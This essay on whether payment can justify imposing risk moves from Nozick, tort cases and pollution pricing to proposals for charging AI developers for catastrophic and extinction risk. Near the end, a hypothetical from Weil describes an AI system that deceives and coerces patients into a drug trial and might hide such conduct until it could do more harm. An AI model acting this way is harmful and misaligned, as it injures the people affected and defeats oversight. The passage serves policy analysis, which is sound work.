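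Nozick argues that people may have a right to forbid the driving only if they pay the driver. This is his reply to the objection that they either have a right to forbid it, and owe nothing, or have no such right, and should leave him alone. They do not have to pay him what their safety is worth to them. If the ban costs the driver an extra $2,000 a year in taxis and is worth $10,000 a year to everyone else, he should receive $2,000 and no share of the remaining $8,000. Nozick allowed the victim of a crossing to complain about this kind of division, but he thinks the driver's case is different because the driver has nothing to sell except not endangering people. As with a blackmailer or a protection racket, people who pay him for that get nothing they would have lacked if he had never existed.

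If this is right, a company that wants to use an unusually dangerous process can't demand that the public compensate it for a ban. It has a claim only if the ban would put it at a disadvantage compared with the normal situation, and losing the largest available profit is not enough.

### Whether payment empties a right

Sobel uses "cross and compensate" for the view that people may cross a boundary without consent if they pay enough. Many of Nozick's fellow libertarians think this view leaves nothing of rights. The legal scholar Randy Barnett objected in 1977 that all rights violations should be forbidden, since "That's what right means", and that only the holder can give up a right, by consenting. The philosopher Eric Mack complained that the view reduces a boundary to a level of well-being below which others may not push someone.

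The objection resembles Coleman and Kraus's puzzle about liability rules. A neighbour who refuses the factory owner's smoke at any price, and gets it anyway, has lost control over his garden, even if she pays him enough that he later admits he is no worse off. Sobel notes that letting her do this fits badly with Nozick's account of ownership, which centres on the right to decide what happens to the thing owned. Nozick accused supporters of redistribution of claiming part-ownership of other people, and cross and compensate seems open to the same charge. It would also make assaulting a desperately poor person cheaper than assaulting a rich one.

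Warren (2026), in *The Background, Failure, and Aftermath of Nozick’s Attempt to Justify the State*, quotes Barnett's objection with some sympathy but thinks it misreads Nozick, who never said that payment makes any crossing acceptable. Nozick's text supports Warren, since it would not let the factory owner override her neighbour's refusal merely because she could afford to, and it forbids assault whatever the attacker pays. Sobel agrees that Nozick meant to limit cross and compensate, but argues that his reasons for the limits are poor. This criticism seems right about the division of gains, partly right about fear, and less convincing about using people as means. Sobel suggests that someone who ends up no worse off has not been sacrificed for others, but the neighbour who refused could still complain that the factory owner treated his decision as irrelevant.

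Warren rejects Nozick's whole strategy for a different reason. Nozick wanted to show that a state could arise without violating anyone's rights. In his story, people living without a government hire protection agencies, and one agency comes to dominate each area. It forbids outsiders to use unreliable methods of justice against its clients, and compensates them by offering its own protection, sometimes at a discount. Warren grants that people could hire agencies and that one could come to dominate, but argues that the prohibition violates the outsiders' rights despite the compensation.

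One problem is that the agency may forbid a method simply because it doesn't know enough about it. Warren separates aggression, such as an armed robber trying to enter a house, from conduct that only makes aggression more likely, such as known robbers meeting for pizza. Householders may use force only against the robber trying to enter. Warren sees no principled place to stop once they may act against anything that makes a crossing more likely.

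Warren also doubts that there is a just price for compensation if the outsiders have not agreed to one. Nozick seems to count an adequate offer as sufficient even if an outsider refuses it. And if people who stay outside get a discount, clients have a reason to leave and wait for one. Warren concludes that once Nozick allowed exceptions for risk and payment, he could not keep them small enough to justify only a minimal state.

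These are good objections to Nozick's argument for the state, but they have less force against compensated risk in general. Warren's conclusion depends on rights that can be overridden only in narrow circumstances, such as an imminent catastrophe or a victim who cannot be asked. The philosopher Robert Paul Wolff, another anarchist critic, agreed that Nozick's premises should lead him to forbid every crossing without consent, but called that conclusion crazy because people could hardly move without encroaching on one another. The distinction between aggression and other conduct also doesn't settle what to do about the epileptic driver or the man at the river, since neither is attacking anyone.

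### The smallest risks

Everyday risks are the hardest cases for a strict view of rights. Sobel's *Self-Ownership and the Conflation Problem* gives the examples of flying a plane that has a one-in-a-trillion chance of crashing onto a particular person, and throwing a stick for a dog when the stick might hit someone out of sight. If imposing any risk on a person's body without consent infringes a powerful right, both acts are wrong. Sobel says such theories conflate the trivial with the serious, because they protect people as strongly against a moment's itching from polluted air as against the theft of a kidney.

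The "cross and compensate" view permits infringing people's rights without their consent if they are fully compensated. This can justify imposing some small risks, since they need only small payments. It also explains why someone may push a stranger out of the path of a bus without asking, since the stranger is better off and needs no payment. But Sobel shows that the view fails in other cases. He imagines a man like the late Howard Hughes, who is very rich and so afraid of contamination that no ordinary sum would reconcile him to slightly dirty air. If everyone exposed must be fully compensated by their own standards, this one man could shut down industry for everyone else.

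The timing of the payment can also matter. Each of a billion people might accept a small sum for a one-in-a-billion chance of dying from pollution. Somebody will probably die, and no sum will leave that person as well off as before. Payment for the risk could therefore make the pollution permissible, while a rule requiring payment for the actual harm would forbid the same pollution.

Sobel prefers to say that even very small risks infringe rights, but that these rights vary in strength. A less serious infringement therefore takes less good to justify. Someone fleeing an attacker may grab a stranger's tennis racket, for example, but may not take the stranger's kidney to save another person's life. The alternative he considers is that very small risks infringe no right, which would permit a lottery in which the state takes the organs of whoever draws the unlucky ticket, so long as each person's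 chance was low.

Libertarians will find this view hard to accept, because it would also permit taxing rich people who would barely notice the loss in order to help people in serious need. But it explains the cases of the plane and the stick better than compensation does. Hardly anyone compensates the people below a flight path for the risk of a crash, and most passengers don't think they are wronging those people. The flight is permissible because it does a good deal of good at very little risk to anyone.

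### The cabin and the dock

An act can be permissible for reasons unrelated to payment and still leave someone owing money. *Voluntary Euthanasia and the Inalienable Right to Life* (Feinberg, 1977) gives a well-known example. A backpacker caught in a sudden blizzard in remote country breaks into an empty cabin and shelters there for three days, eating the owner's food and burning the furniture to keep warm. Feinberg thought the backpacker was justified in doing this and owed the owner compensation.

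Philosophers often describe such cases by distinguishing between infringing a right and violating it. Vallentyne (2011) explains in *Nozick’s Libertarian Theory of Justice* that a person infringes a right by crossing the boundary it protects without authorization, and violates it only if the crossing also lacks a conclusive justification. Lightly striking someone might be permissible if it were the only way to save millions of lives, but the person who did it might still owe an apology or compensation. On this account, the backpacker infringes the cabin owner's rights without violating them.

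The backpacker may break in because of the storm. If he had broken in on a sunny weekend, burned the same chairs and left enough cash to cover everything, he would have paid just as much but had no right to be there. If he were caught in the blizzard with no money and little prospect of earning any, few people would say that he must freeze. He has a duty to pay because he saved himself at the owner's expense, but that duty doesn't make the break-in permissible.

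The best-known legal case is the Supreme Court of Minnesota's *Vincent v. Lake Erie Transp. Co* (1910). In November 1905 the steamship *Reynolds* was unloading at a dock in Duluth when a violent storm began. By the time the cargo was off, the wind had reached 50 miles an hour and no tug would come out. The crew kept the ship tied up, replacing the ropes as they wore through, while the waves threw it against the dock and did $500 of damage.

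The court found that the crew had acted prudently and that nobody could have expected them to sail into the storm. It still made the shipowner pay, because the crew had deliberately protected the ship in a way that damaged the dock. Justice O'Brien wrote that the shipowner would have owed nothing if the storm had thrown a disabled ship against the dock. He compared the crew to a starving man who takes food without moral guilt but must pay for it when he can. Two judges dissented because they thought that a careful captain was not at fault, and that anyone who builds a dock and contracts with ships to use it takes the risk of storm damage.

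Christie (2006), in *The Unwarranted Conclusions Drawn From Vincent v. Lake Erie Transportation Co*, warns against drawing broad conclusions from the decision. The case concerned damage to one party's property to save another's, and nothing suggests that the crew's lives were in danger. Christie argues that a person who destroys property to save a life owes no compensation, and that most legal authority agrees. He also denies that private people may destroy someone else's property to save their own. If Christie is right about saving lives, Feinberg's backpacker may owe less than Feinberg thought. But that would further weaken the link between permission and payment, since a person could be permitted to destroy property without owing compensation for it.

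According to Christie, Feinberg held that the backpacker would have violated the owner's rights after all if he never paid. A simpler reading of this is that a backpacker who could pay and doesn't commits a separate wrong by keeping the money. It could also be taken to mean that paying later makes the break-in permissible, but then nobody could say during the storm whether he was doing anything wrong.

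John Oberdiek rejects the distinction between infringing and violating a right. In "Lost in Moral Space" (2004), he argues that a right should be understood as already including its exceptions. On that view, the cabin owner never had a right to keep out someone who would otherwise freeze. The duty to pay then needs another explanation, such as that it would be unfair to leave the owner with the whole cost of the rescue. With or without the distinction, compensation settles who should bear the loss.

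### Exchanging risks

Most risks are not imposed in emergencies like a blizzard. People drive to the cinema, and nobody thinks they need an emergency to justify the danger to pedestrians. Nozick discusses a suggestion by the legal scholar Charles Fried that people would agree to let one another impose ordinary risks of death, because each gains the freedom to pursue his own ends in return. On this view, a driver may endanger other people on the road without paying them, because they may endanger him in the same way.

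Nozick thought explicit payments would be fairer, though cumbersome. Suppose 1,000 drivers each owe every other driver $1 a year for the risk they impose. Everyone owes $999 and is due $999, so the debts cancel and no one needs to pay. But a woman who only walks would be due $1,000 and owe almost nothing. Fried's pool gives her no credit for imposing so little risk. It also does little for children who die before they are old enough to drive. Sobel cites the philosopher Peter Railton's objection that people impose very unequal risks on one another.

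In *Emergent Problems and Optimal Solutions*, a thesis supervised by the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson, Rabinowitz (1978) argued that Nozick was wrong to treat each risky act as an isolated event between one person who creates a risk and another who bears it. Almost everyone does both, often with many people at once. Rabinowitz thought it would be better to have public rules about who may take which risks, made by people chosen democratically.

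The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson developed a similar idea in "Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance" (2003). He starts from a right not to be exposed to risk by others, which would forbid nearly everything if it had no exceptions. He argues that exposing someone to a risk is acceptable if it belongs to an equitable social system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. Driving can pass this test even for the woman who only walks, if she benefits from ambulances and deliveries and the rules keep cars slow near pavements. In *The Ethics of Risk* (2013), Hansson added that each person exposed should have as much influence over the risk as everyone exposed can have without losing the benefits that justify it.

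Everyone must benefit, because a fair exchange of risks is not enough to make imposing them permissible. If a thousand people took turns playing Russian roulette on one another as they slept, they would impose equal risks, and any debts between them would cancel out. But none of them would be permitted to pull the trigger, because the practice does nobody any good that could justify the danger.

In "Liability and Risk" (1996), David McCarthy argued that what people owe should depend on the risk they impose, not on whether it happens to cause harm. A careless driver who gets home safely would then owe as much as an equally careless one who hits a child. But this is a theory of what people owe, and McCarthy also thinks that everyone has a right not to have risks imposed on them. Paying for the risk would settle the driver's debt without showing that the carelessness was permissible.

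Oberdiek's *Imposing Risk* (2017) uses contractualism to judge when imposing a risk is permissible. On this theory, an act is wrong if principles that nobody could reasonably reject would forbid it. Applying it means looking at each exposed person's reasons, not only at total costs and benefits. The woman who only walks could hardly reject all driving, given what she and others would lose without it. But she could reject a rule that let drivers race past her house for fun, and a small payment from each driver would not remove her reason for rejecting it.

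Money can still matter on these views. If a chemical plant endangers one village and supplies medicine to a whole country, the villagers bear far more than their share of the risk. Payments might help correct that and make the arrangement fair. Without them, the villagers could reasonably object to an arrangement they would otherwise accept. But the payments would not give the plant's owner a right to choose the level of danger, and they would not justify the risk if the plant's product was not worth it.

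## Who could grant permission to endanger everyone

A homeowner can let a stranger park on her drive for $10 because the drive is hers. It is much harder to say who could sell permission to endanger everyone alive. A company could ask each person at risk, or apply to a government or an international body, but some of the people it might affect have not been born, so they cannot answer.

### The taxi at the drawbridge

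In Häggström's example, a taxi driver asks the family of three in the back seat whether he should try to jump a rising drawbridge. The jump would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of a crash that kills everyone in the car. The family refuses, and if the driver accepts their answer, he has done nothing worse than make a reckless suggestion.

Häggström compares him with Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, who in August 2025 was deciding whether to release GPT-5. The passengers know the odds of a crash, but nobody has a reliable estimate of the chance that a new AI model will seize control from humans or kill them. The possible benefits and losses are also far larger with AI. And the driver asks his passengers, whereas Altman had asked few or none of the world's eight billion people. Häggström thinks all three differences give Altman a stronger duty of restraint than the driver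 has.

OpenAI released GPT-5 the day after the date on Häggström's paper, and no catastrophe followed. But if the risk was serious, the good outcome doesn't show that OpenAI was entitled to take it, just as the empty chamber doesn't excuse the man who pulled the revolver's trigger.

The difference in stakes is a less obvious reason for restraint. Suppose one passenger is having a heart attack and the hospital is across the canal. If waiting for the bridge adds 10 percentage points to her chance of dying, she might sensibly accept a 1% risk of a crash. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson reasons similarly about AI. Häggström reports that Aaronson uses "Faust parameter" to mean the highest probability of human extinction that a person would accept in exchange for continued AI development. Aaronson puts his own at 2%, because other things also threaten humanity and AI might save us from them.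 Häggström gives no figure of his own, but he judges the current risk to be above 10% and much too high.

The heart attack gives the passengers a reason to agree, but the driver still has to ask them. The two healthy relatives would be risking their lives for someone else's benefit, and one of them might refuse. Likewise, Aaronson would accept a 2% risk, but that gives neither him nor a company that agrees with him any authority to impose it on someone who would accept only one in a million.

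Häggström also warns against applying such a limit to each release separately. If GPT-5 is allowed a 2% risk of extinction, so are GPT-6 and every new model from OpenAI's competitors. Someone who accepts the risk from one release has not agreed to the risk from all of them. If the risks are independent, 35 releases at 2% each would make extinction more likely than not.

Using an AI product doesn't mean accepting the risk of a catastrophe. People who get into a taxi accept the ordinary danger of traffic, but they don't agree to stunts by paying for the ride. The same catastrophe would also kill people who have never used a chatbot, along with OpenAI's customers. In Häggström's taxi example, a person who has never used one is like a sailor on the ship waiting at the bridge. The taxi might land on him, and even the polite driver didn't ask for his permission.

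### Everyone's veto

Doctors need a patient's informed consent before they operate, and Häggström considers whether companies need the same from everyone they endanger. A surgeon can respect one patient's refusal and still operate on others, but an AI company can't exempt one person from the risk of human extinction, so respecting a single refusal would mean stopping altogether. If only one in a million people refused, that would still be about 8,000 people worldwide.

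Sven Ove Hansson, whom Häggström cites, thinks that if each person has a veto, no project that affects many people can go ahead. If they don't, he thinks we shouldn't call the arrangement informed consent, because it "leaves individuals without the right to opt out". Strict libertarian theories have the same difficulty with pollution. In *The Ethics of Pollution Pricing*, Heutel and Kelleher (2024) think these theories can avoid it only by giving some moral weight to good consequences, as Nozick did when he allowed some boundary crossings without consent.

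People may impose some risks without everyone's agreement, because a universal veto would forbid too much, including railways and power stations. But a railway is a poor precedent for a substantial risk of killing everyone. Someone who objects to a railway runs a very small risk, probably benefits from the trains, and can campaign to close a line that turns out to be dangerous, whereas nobody could reverse a decision that led to human extinction.

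The size of the risk matters too. Häggström accepts that crossing a street has a minute chance of setting off a global disaster, and he wouldn't object to GPT-5 if its chance of ending civilization were 10^-30. If the chance were one in a million, the expected number of deaths among eight billion people would be 8,000. He takes that figure very seriously but doesn't treat it as decisive, because philosophers still disagree about how to weigh tiny probabilities of enormous losses.

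Paying people who accept a risk doesn't remove the veto of those who refuse. Suppose a company offers everyone $1,000 to accept the risk, and seven billion people take the money while a billion refuse. Those who took it may have given up their own right to complain, but they can't give up that right for the others, and the company can't build a machine that endangers only the people it paid.

### A reactor's licence and its insurance

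Häggström concludes that AI companies need collective consent through democratic institutions. He wants elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it, but he saw no such elections in 2025. Governments already accept many risks for their citizens, including citizens who voted against them. A government has some right to do this if people can find out what it has decided, challenge the decision and vote the government out.

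Some official decisions don't meet that standard. Before the first nuclear test in July 1945, scientists on the American bomb project considered whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth. They thought it very unlikely, but Häggström notes that their 1946 report still called for further work. The government had authorised the project, but the test was secret, so the public could neither accept nor reject the risk.

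Civil nuclear power has a more open procedure. In the United States, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission examines a proposed reactor's design, site and emergency plans, and people who live nearby can ask for a hearing. The Commission may grant a licence only if it finds that the reactor will adequately protect public health and safety. In January 2022 it refused Oklo's application for a small reactor in Idaho because the company had not supplied enough information about possible accidents and safety systems.

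A separate law, the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, secures money for victims. The operator of a large reactor must buy private insurance, and if an accident costs more than the policy covers, every such operator in the country pays a share afterwards. The Act caps total liability. If damages exceeded the cap, Congress would have to decide whether to provide more.

The insurance is a condition of the licence, so an operator who lets it lapse may not run the reactor. But buying twice as much insurance doesn't make up for a cracked pressure vessel. The premium goes to an insurer, which has no authority to accept a risk for the reactor's neighbours. If the reactor runs safely for 40 years, those neighbours receive nothing from the policy, so it would be strange to say that they had sold their permission.

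The cap is further evidence that payment doesn't make the reactor permissible. If full compensation justified the risk, the scheme would fail in the worst accidents, when losses could exceed the limit. People living near planned reactors in North and South Carolina challenged the cap in *Duke Power Co. v. Carolina Environmental Study Group* (1978), and the U.S. Supreme Court upheld it. The trial court had found that the reactors would probably not be completed without the Act's protection. So the scheme helped make nuclear power affordable, but the Commission still had to decide whether the reactors were safe enough.

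*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) proposes compulsory catastrophe insurance for AI developers, which might make them more careful without giving them permission to endanger anyone. An AI equivalent of a nuclear reactor licence would require an official to decide that a particular model was safe enough to build or release. The New York and California laws on AI developers don't provide for such a decision. If a government owned shares in an AI developer, it would stand to profit from the risk it was supposed to judge.

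### Across the border

Even with a well-run licensing system, a government can accept risks only on behalf of its own public. After the Chernobyl reactor exploded in Soviet Ukraine in 1986, British officials restricted the sale of sheep from some Welsh farms until 2012. The Soviet government had never asked Welsh farmers whether they accepted its reactors, and it didn't compensate them.

The Price-Anderson scheme can cover injuries abroad from an accident inside the United States. A Canadian might therefore be able to claim compensation, although she had no vote for the government that licensed the reactor. In Europe, the Espoo Convention of 1991 requires governments to notify and consult neighbouring countries about projects, including nuclear power stations, that could seriously affect them. The neighbours can object to a project but can't veto it.

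This gap is much larger for a technology that could kill people everywhere. Americans make up about 4% of the world's population. If they held the kind of election Häggström wants and voted to accept the risk from AI, they would still have no authority to accept it for the other 96%.

A government may not be free to accept such a risk for its own people. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden argue in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) that international law already obliges states to reduce the risk of human extinction from AI. They rely on the human right to life and the precautionary principle, under which scientific uncertainty is no excuse for delaying action against serious and irreversible harm. Lawyers still disagree about what that principle requires, so their claim is more an interpretation of the law than a settled rule. If they are right, a government that sold permission to impose the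 risk would be selling an exemption from its own duty to protect people.

Druzin and colleagues also found that no international framework dealt with this danger. They describe the Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI as the first binding treaty on the technology's risks, but it doesn't specifically address extinction.

Governments have created international bodies to grant other permissions, such as the International Seabed Authority, which can license mining on the deep ocean floor and charge for it. The treaty behind it treats the minerals there as the common heritage of humankind. A similar body for AI could represent far more of the people at risk than any one government does. It would still face countries that refused to join, as the United States has refused to join the seabed treaty, and dictators who voted on behalf of people they don't represent. Some people would also be outvoted,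 but they would have a weaker complaint than people who were never consulted.

A more basic limit of the seabed comparison is that humankind does not own each person's life in the way it may collectively own the minerals. An international body could therefore legitimately regulate a danger, and accept small risks as part of a fair system, without having the right to sell people's lives for revenue.

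### People who cannot answer

A catastrophe would also affect people who do not yet exist. Häggström cites the philosopher Nick Bostrom's conservative estimate that 10^16 humans could live on Earth in the future. If we count them, a one-in-a-million chance of extinction has an expected loss of 10 billion lives instead of 8,000. Häggström has some sympathy with this reasoning but considers it impractical and unnecessary, since the deaths of people alive today are reason enough to act.

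Philosophers disagree about whether extinction can wrong the people it prevents from existing. The case is simpler if a disaster leaves survivors, because their descendants would live in a damaged world and could complain about the decision that damaged it. Those descendants can't take part in the decision, so someone would have to make it for them.

Parents make decisions for children who are too young to consent. They may agree to risky surgery that a baby needs, but they may not enter the baby in a dangerous experiment in return for a new car. By the same reasoning, people alive today might accept some risk from AI if AI were likely to protect later generations from something worse, which is roughly Aaronson's argument. But a payment that they had received and spent themselves could not justify imposing the risk on those generations.

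### Selling indulgences

The philosopher Robert Goodin's *Selling Environmental Indulgences* (1994) compared pollution taxes and tradable pollution permits to the medieval Church's sale of indulgences. According to The Conversation's *The Catholic view on indulgences and how they work today*, an indulgence reduced or removed the punishment a person owed for sin. The pope drew on a "treasury of merits" earned by Christ, the Virgin Mary and the saints to satisfy the punishment still due. By Martin Luther's time, priests were selling certificates of indulgence to raise money for projects such as St Peter's Basilica in Rome.

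Sellers of indulgences and sellers of pollution permits both take money for a release that may not be theirs to give, although an indulgence dealt with sins already committed and a permit allows future pollution. Goodin begins *Selling Environmental Indulgences* with the economists' observation that nobody owns clean air or the climate, so nobody can sue a person who uses them without paying, and a person who wanted to pay for permission would have nobody to pay. Economists usually recommend that the government charge for their use, and Goodin asks what gives the government the right to do so.

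Beder's *Ethics of Tradeable Pollution Rights* (1996) summarises an earlier version of his argument under five headings. The last column below shows how well each objection holds up if the seller spends the money well.

| Objection | Goodin's reason | If the money does real good |
|---|---|---|
| The seller doesn't own it | Nature is no more the government's to sell than God's forgiveness was the Church's | The objection stands |
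| Nobody should sell it | There may be good reasons to permit pollution, but profit isn't one of them | Spending on the poor reduces the unfairness, but wealth still helps decide who pollutes |
| The sale makes a wrong look right | A charge, unlike a fine, suggests official approval | The objection stands if the act is wrong |
| The sale indulges only some people | Nature can tolerate a few polluters, and the sale fills every available place | The objection stands, since the number of polluters is the same |
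| Money can't repair the wrong | Paying people doesn't repay nature, and bought goods may not replace a clean environment | Compensation may answer it when the victims are people and their losses are replaceable |

The objection about ownership has two versions. If nature has an integrity of its own, no human being can waive it. If people are only stewards of nature for later generations, they betray that trust by selling permission to destroy it. Either way, a government has no right to make the sale, even if it spends all the money on hospitals.

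Goodin's critics mostly reply that governments are selling only a limited right to use the atmosphere. Dirix, Peeters and Sterckx (2016), in *Emissions trading ethics*, draw on Simon Caney and Cameron Hepburn, who distinguish such a right from ownership. A carbon permit lets a company emit a fixed amount for a limited time, under a cap that falls each year. Buying one is like paying an entrance fee to hike in an old forest, which gives the hiker no ownership of the trees and may help to preserve them. Because the cap protects the atmosphere, Dirix and colleagues think a good steward could support it.

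Page (2011), in *Cashing in on climate change*, argues that some emissions are necessary for human life, so it would be absurd to treat every tonne of carbon dioxide like litter in the Grand Canyon. Beckerman and Pasek (2003), in *The Morality of Market Mechanisms to Control Pollution*, reject three moral objections to pollution charges, including the complaint that selling indulgences unfairly favours the rich.

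The distinction between owning and using is a good answer for carbon permits under a strict cap. Heutel and Kelleher explain that Goodin himself separated two claims economists make for pollution prices. The more ambitious claim is that the right price produces the right amount of pollution, and the modest one is that a price is a cheap way to keep pollution within a limit chosen on other grounds. On the modest claim, a public body first decides how much pollution to allow, and the price only determines who emits it. The reactor licence follows a similar order, because the decision about safety must come before the insurance can be of any use.

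Caney also argues that humanity as a whole may charge for using the atmosphere and spend the revenue on causes that benefit everyone. This answers Goodin's first objection by naming a better owner. Those causes are a reason to approve of how humanity spends the money, but they don't make humanity the owner.

These replies are much less helpful to a company that wants to buy permission to risk human extinction. Extinction is permanent, unlike a carbon permit, which expires. A regulator can cap emissions using estimates of what the atmosphere can absorb, but nobody has a reliable estimate of how many advanced AI models can be released safely. Humanity also cannot sell access to the people at risk, because they are not a shared resource.

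Goodin also objected, as Dirix and colleagues describe it, that a person who sells the natural conditions for human life gives up what she needs in order to use the money. This objection applies more strongly to extinction than to pollution, because a single carbon permit hardly takes away those conditions. A company could avoid part of this problem by paying early, for example by building hospitals before it released a dangerous model. The patients would benefit, perhaps for many years, but they could not give the company permission to endanger everybody else.

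## Charging AI developers for catastrophic risk

A developer that releases an AI model with a small chance of causing a catastrophe usually pays nothing for creating that risk. If a catastrophe happens, survivors may recover some of their losses by suing, but if it doesn't, the developer owes nothing to the people it endangered. Several economists and lawyers want to charge developers for the risk itself.

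### The case for a price

An externality is a cost that falls on people outside a transaction. The price of a chatbot subscription covers electricity and engineers' wages, but not the risk that the model will help somebody attack a power grid. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), companies have less incentive to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace. A company that delays a release for more testing also risks losing customers to a less cautious competitor. A charge on risk would reduce that disadvantage, because the less cautious company would pay more.

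The obvious amount to charge is the expected harm:

expected harm = probability of the harm × size of the loss

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) puts a dollar figure on the loss. U.S. agencies value an average American's life at about $10 million when they write safety rules. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than the roughly $85,000 the American economy produces per person each year. The table extends the calculation to smaller risks and to about 340 million Americans.

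| Chance that everyone dies | Expected harm per person | Expected harm to all Americans |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | $100,000 | $34 trillion |
| 1 in 10,000 | $1,000 | $340 billion |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | $10 | $3.4 billion |

Suppose a developer had to pay these sums and its new model carried a one-in-10,000 risk. A test that cut the risk by a tenth would save the developer $34 billion, so it would run the test even if the test cost $10 billion. It would release the model only if it expected to earn more than the remaining charge. Officials wouldn't need to know which test to order, which is the usual advantage of a price, but they would need to know the probability. Cooter recommended prices for cases where officials can measure the harm.

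Jones uses the $100,000, which is what a person would be willing to pay to remove the risk, to estimate how much society should spend on making AI safer, and does not propose charging developers. In the model, the ratio of safety spending to consumption should equal the responsiveness of the risk to spending, times the size of the risk, times the value of a person's remaining life in years of consumption. With low values for the first two, this is 0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8%. Jones's baseline assumptions give 15.8% of national income. If spending did not reduce the risk, the best level of spending in the model would be zero, even though the expected harm would be just as large.

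A price for permission requires a different figure from the $10 million. A person can pay no more than she owns to escape a risk, but she can ask for any amount before she agrees to bear it. Nozick's full compensation depends on the amount she would ask for. Also, someone who accepts $10 for a one-in-a-million risk of death has not agreed to die for $10 million, yet that figure comes largely from studies of small risks, such as the extra pay that people accept for slightly more dangerous jobs.

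### A company cannot lose more than it owns

The simplest way to charge for a disaster is to make the company pay for the damage afterwards, but this charges too little when the damage could exceed what the company is worth. Suppose a company worth $200 billion takes a 1% chance of causing $10 trillion of harm. The law normally limits shareholders' losses to their investment, so victims could collect at most $200 billion. The expected harm is $100 billion, but the company's expected loss is only $2 billion.

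Weil points out in *Your AI Breaks It?* that once a disaster is large enough to bankrupt a company, the company has no financial reason to keep it from getting larger. One reader of his *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* replied that the prospect of bankruptcy would be deterrent enough. That prospect might well make managers more careful, but if 10,000 deaths would already bankrupt the company, it gains nothing financially from a precaution that would keep the toll from rising to a million.

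Lawyers call a company "judgment-proof" if it could not pay the damages a court might award. Trout considered whether AI developers could pay a $20 billion liability, roughly the most that commercial insurers cover for any one company. In 2025 Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could easily have paid that much, but a liability that size might have bankrupted smaller developers, including Anthropic, then worth about $60 billion. Even a developer worth $1.75 trillion could be judgment-proof. Its share price could collapse after a disaster, and the whole $1.75 trillion would cover less than a fifth of a $10 trillion loss.

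Charging in advance avoids part of this problem. A one-in-10,000 chance of causing $10 trillion of harm has an expected harm of $1 billion. A large developer could pay $1 billion before releasing a model, although it could never pay $10 trillion afterwards.

### Apocalypse insurance

In 2023 Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the dangers of advanced AI, suggested that developers should have to buy "apocalypse insurance". Ordinary liability insurance would be useless, because an insurer would sell cover against the end of the world cheaply, knowing that nobody would be left to make a claim. Soares therefore proposed that developers directly pay the people they endanger, in advance, and pay more if they behaved more recklessly.

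Soares addresses his argument to libertarians, who generally distrust regulation but believe people should pay for the damage they do. He thinks a company is in effect stealing from other people if it risks their lives, keeps the gains when things go well and can't pay when things go badly. He compares the payment to a very small sum that airlines might owe people who live below their routes.

In the discussion that followed, one critic tried to calculate the premium, using a forecast of a 0.38% chance of an AI apocalypse before 2100 and valuing the world at 20 years of its economic output, or about $2,000 trillion. Spread over 77 years, the industry's bill came to about $100 billion a year. By the same arithmetic, anyone whose work had a one-in-25-million chance of destroying the world would owe $1 million a year, and the critic wasn't sure whether this was fair or ridiculous. Others objected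 that there are no data for estimating such a probability, and that officials who could choose the figure could use it to punish almost any activity.

Soares had suggested that developers might pay partly with a share of the wealth their technology creates. The same critic objected that a company planning to keep 10% of the future's resources could promise to keep only 9%. On paper, that 1% would be worth far more than $100 billion a year, but the company would carry on as before.

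Another participant would accept a 16% chance of death for $1 million, but would refuse any sum if he already had $50 million. One person like this, or like Howard Hughes in Sobel's example, could block the scheme if the company had to satisfy everyone it endangered.

Soares answered that he wanted to show that even a strict believer in free markets should object to developers taking this risk without paying for it. He had not meant to offer a workable policy. He doubts the world could run such a scheme and advocates a government-enforced international halt to AI development.

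He is right about that, but his scheme also treats payment as buying the right to impose the risk. If people can refuse the money, the company needs everyone's consent. If an official sets the premium and nobody can refuse it, the scheme is a liability rule, under which the government forces eight billion people to sell some of their safety.

### Damages for disasters that did not happen

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, would charge developers for risk through lawsuits. Under current American law, he says, people injured by an AI system usually have to prove that its developer was careless, and courts do not count leaving the system unbuilt as a precaution the developer should have taken. Weil would make developers strictly liable, as people who blast rock or keep tigers already are. Because nobody could collect the damages from a large enough disaster, he would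 have courts award punitive damages in smaller cases that could have gone much worse.

His example is an AI system that runs a clinical trial for a risky drug. When it can't find enough volunteers honestly, it deceives and coerces patients into taking part, and some of them fall ill and sue. The system has shown that it will harm people to reach its goal. A more capable system might have hidden this until it could do far more damage.

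Weil's *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* gives a formula for each victim's share of the punitive damages:

S = N × (CP ÷ CT) × (EP ÷ EA)

N is the expected harm from disasters too large to compensate. CP is the victim's loss, and CT is all the harm the developer could be expected to cause that courts could make it pay for. The last fraction compares EP, which measures how closely the victim's injury is related to the catastrophic risk, with EA, the average of that measure for the harms counted in CT. EP is 1 if precautions that halved this kind of injury would also halve the catastrophic risk.

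Suppose the system had a one-in-100,000 chance of killing a million people when its developer released it. At $10 million per life, the loss would be $10 trillion, so N is $100 million. If CT is $50 million and one patient has lost $1 million, she accounts for 2% of the compensable harm. If her injury is as closely related to the catastrophic risk as the average injury, she receives 2% of N, or $2 million, in punitive damages on top of her $1 million in compensation. If it is twice as closely related, she receives $4 million in punitive damages.

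The formula makes it harder for developers to reduce their punitive damages by preventing only the smaller injuries. If the company halves CT to $25 million but leaves N unchanged, a patient who loses $1 million now accounts for 4% of the harm and receives $4 million in punitive damages. The company still expects to pay $100 million in total punitive damages. To reduce that amount, it has to make the catastrophe less likely or eliminate compensable injuries entirely.

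The figures become much larger if the danger is human extinction. A one-in-a-million chance of killing eight billion people would raise N to $80 billion and the first patient's punitive award to $1.6 billion. American courts normally require malice or recklessness for punitive damages, though a legislature could change that rule. It could not change the constitutional limit on how far punitive damages can exceed compensation.

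Juries would also have to estimate N. In *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, a podcast interview with Daniel Filan, Weil says that rough estimates are good enough if they are not consistently too high or too low, because developers respond to what they expect to pay on average. This argument is more convincing for a company that faces hundreds of modest claims than for one that faces two or three, any of which could bankrupt it.

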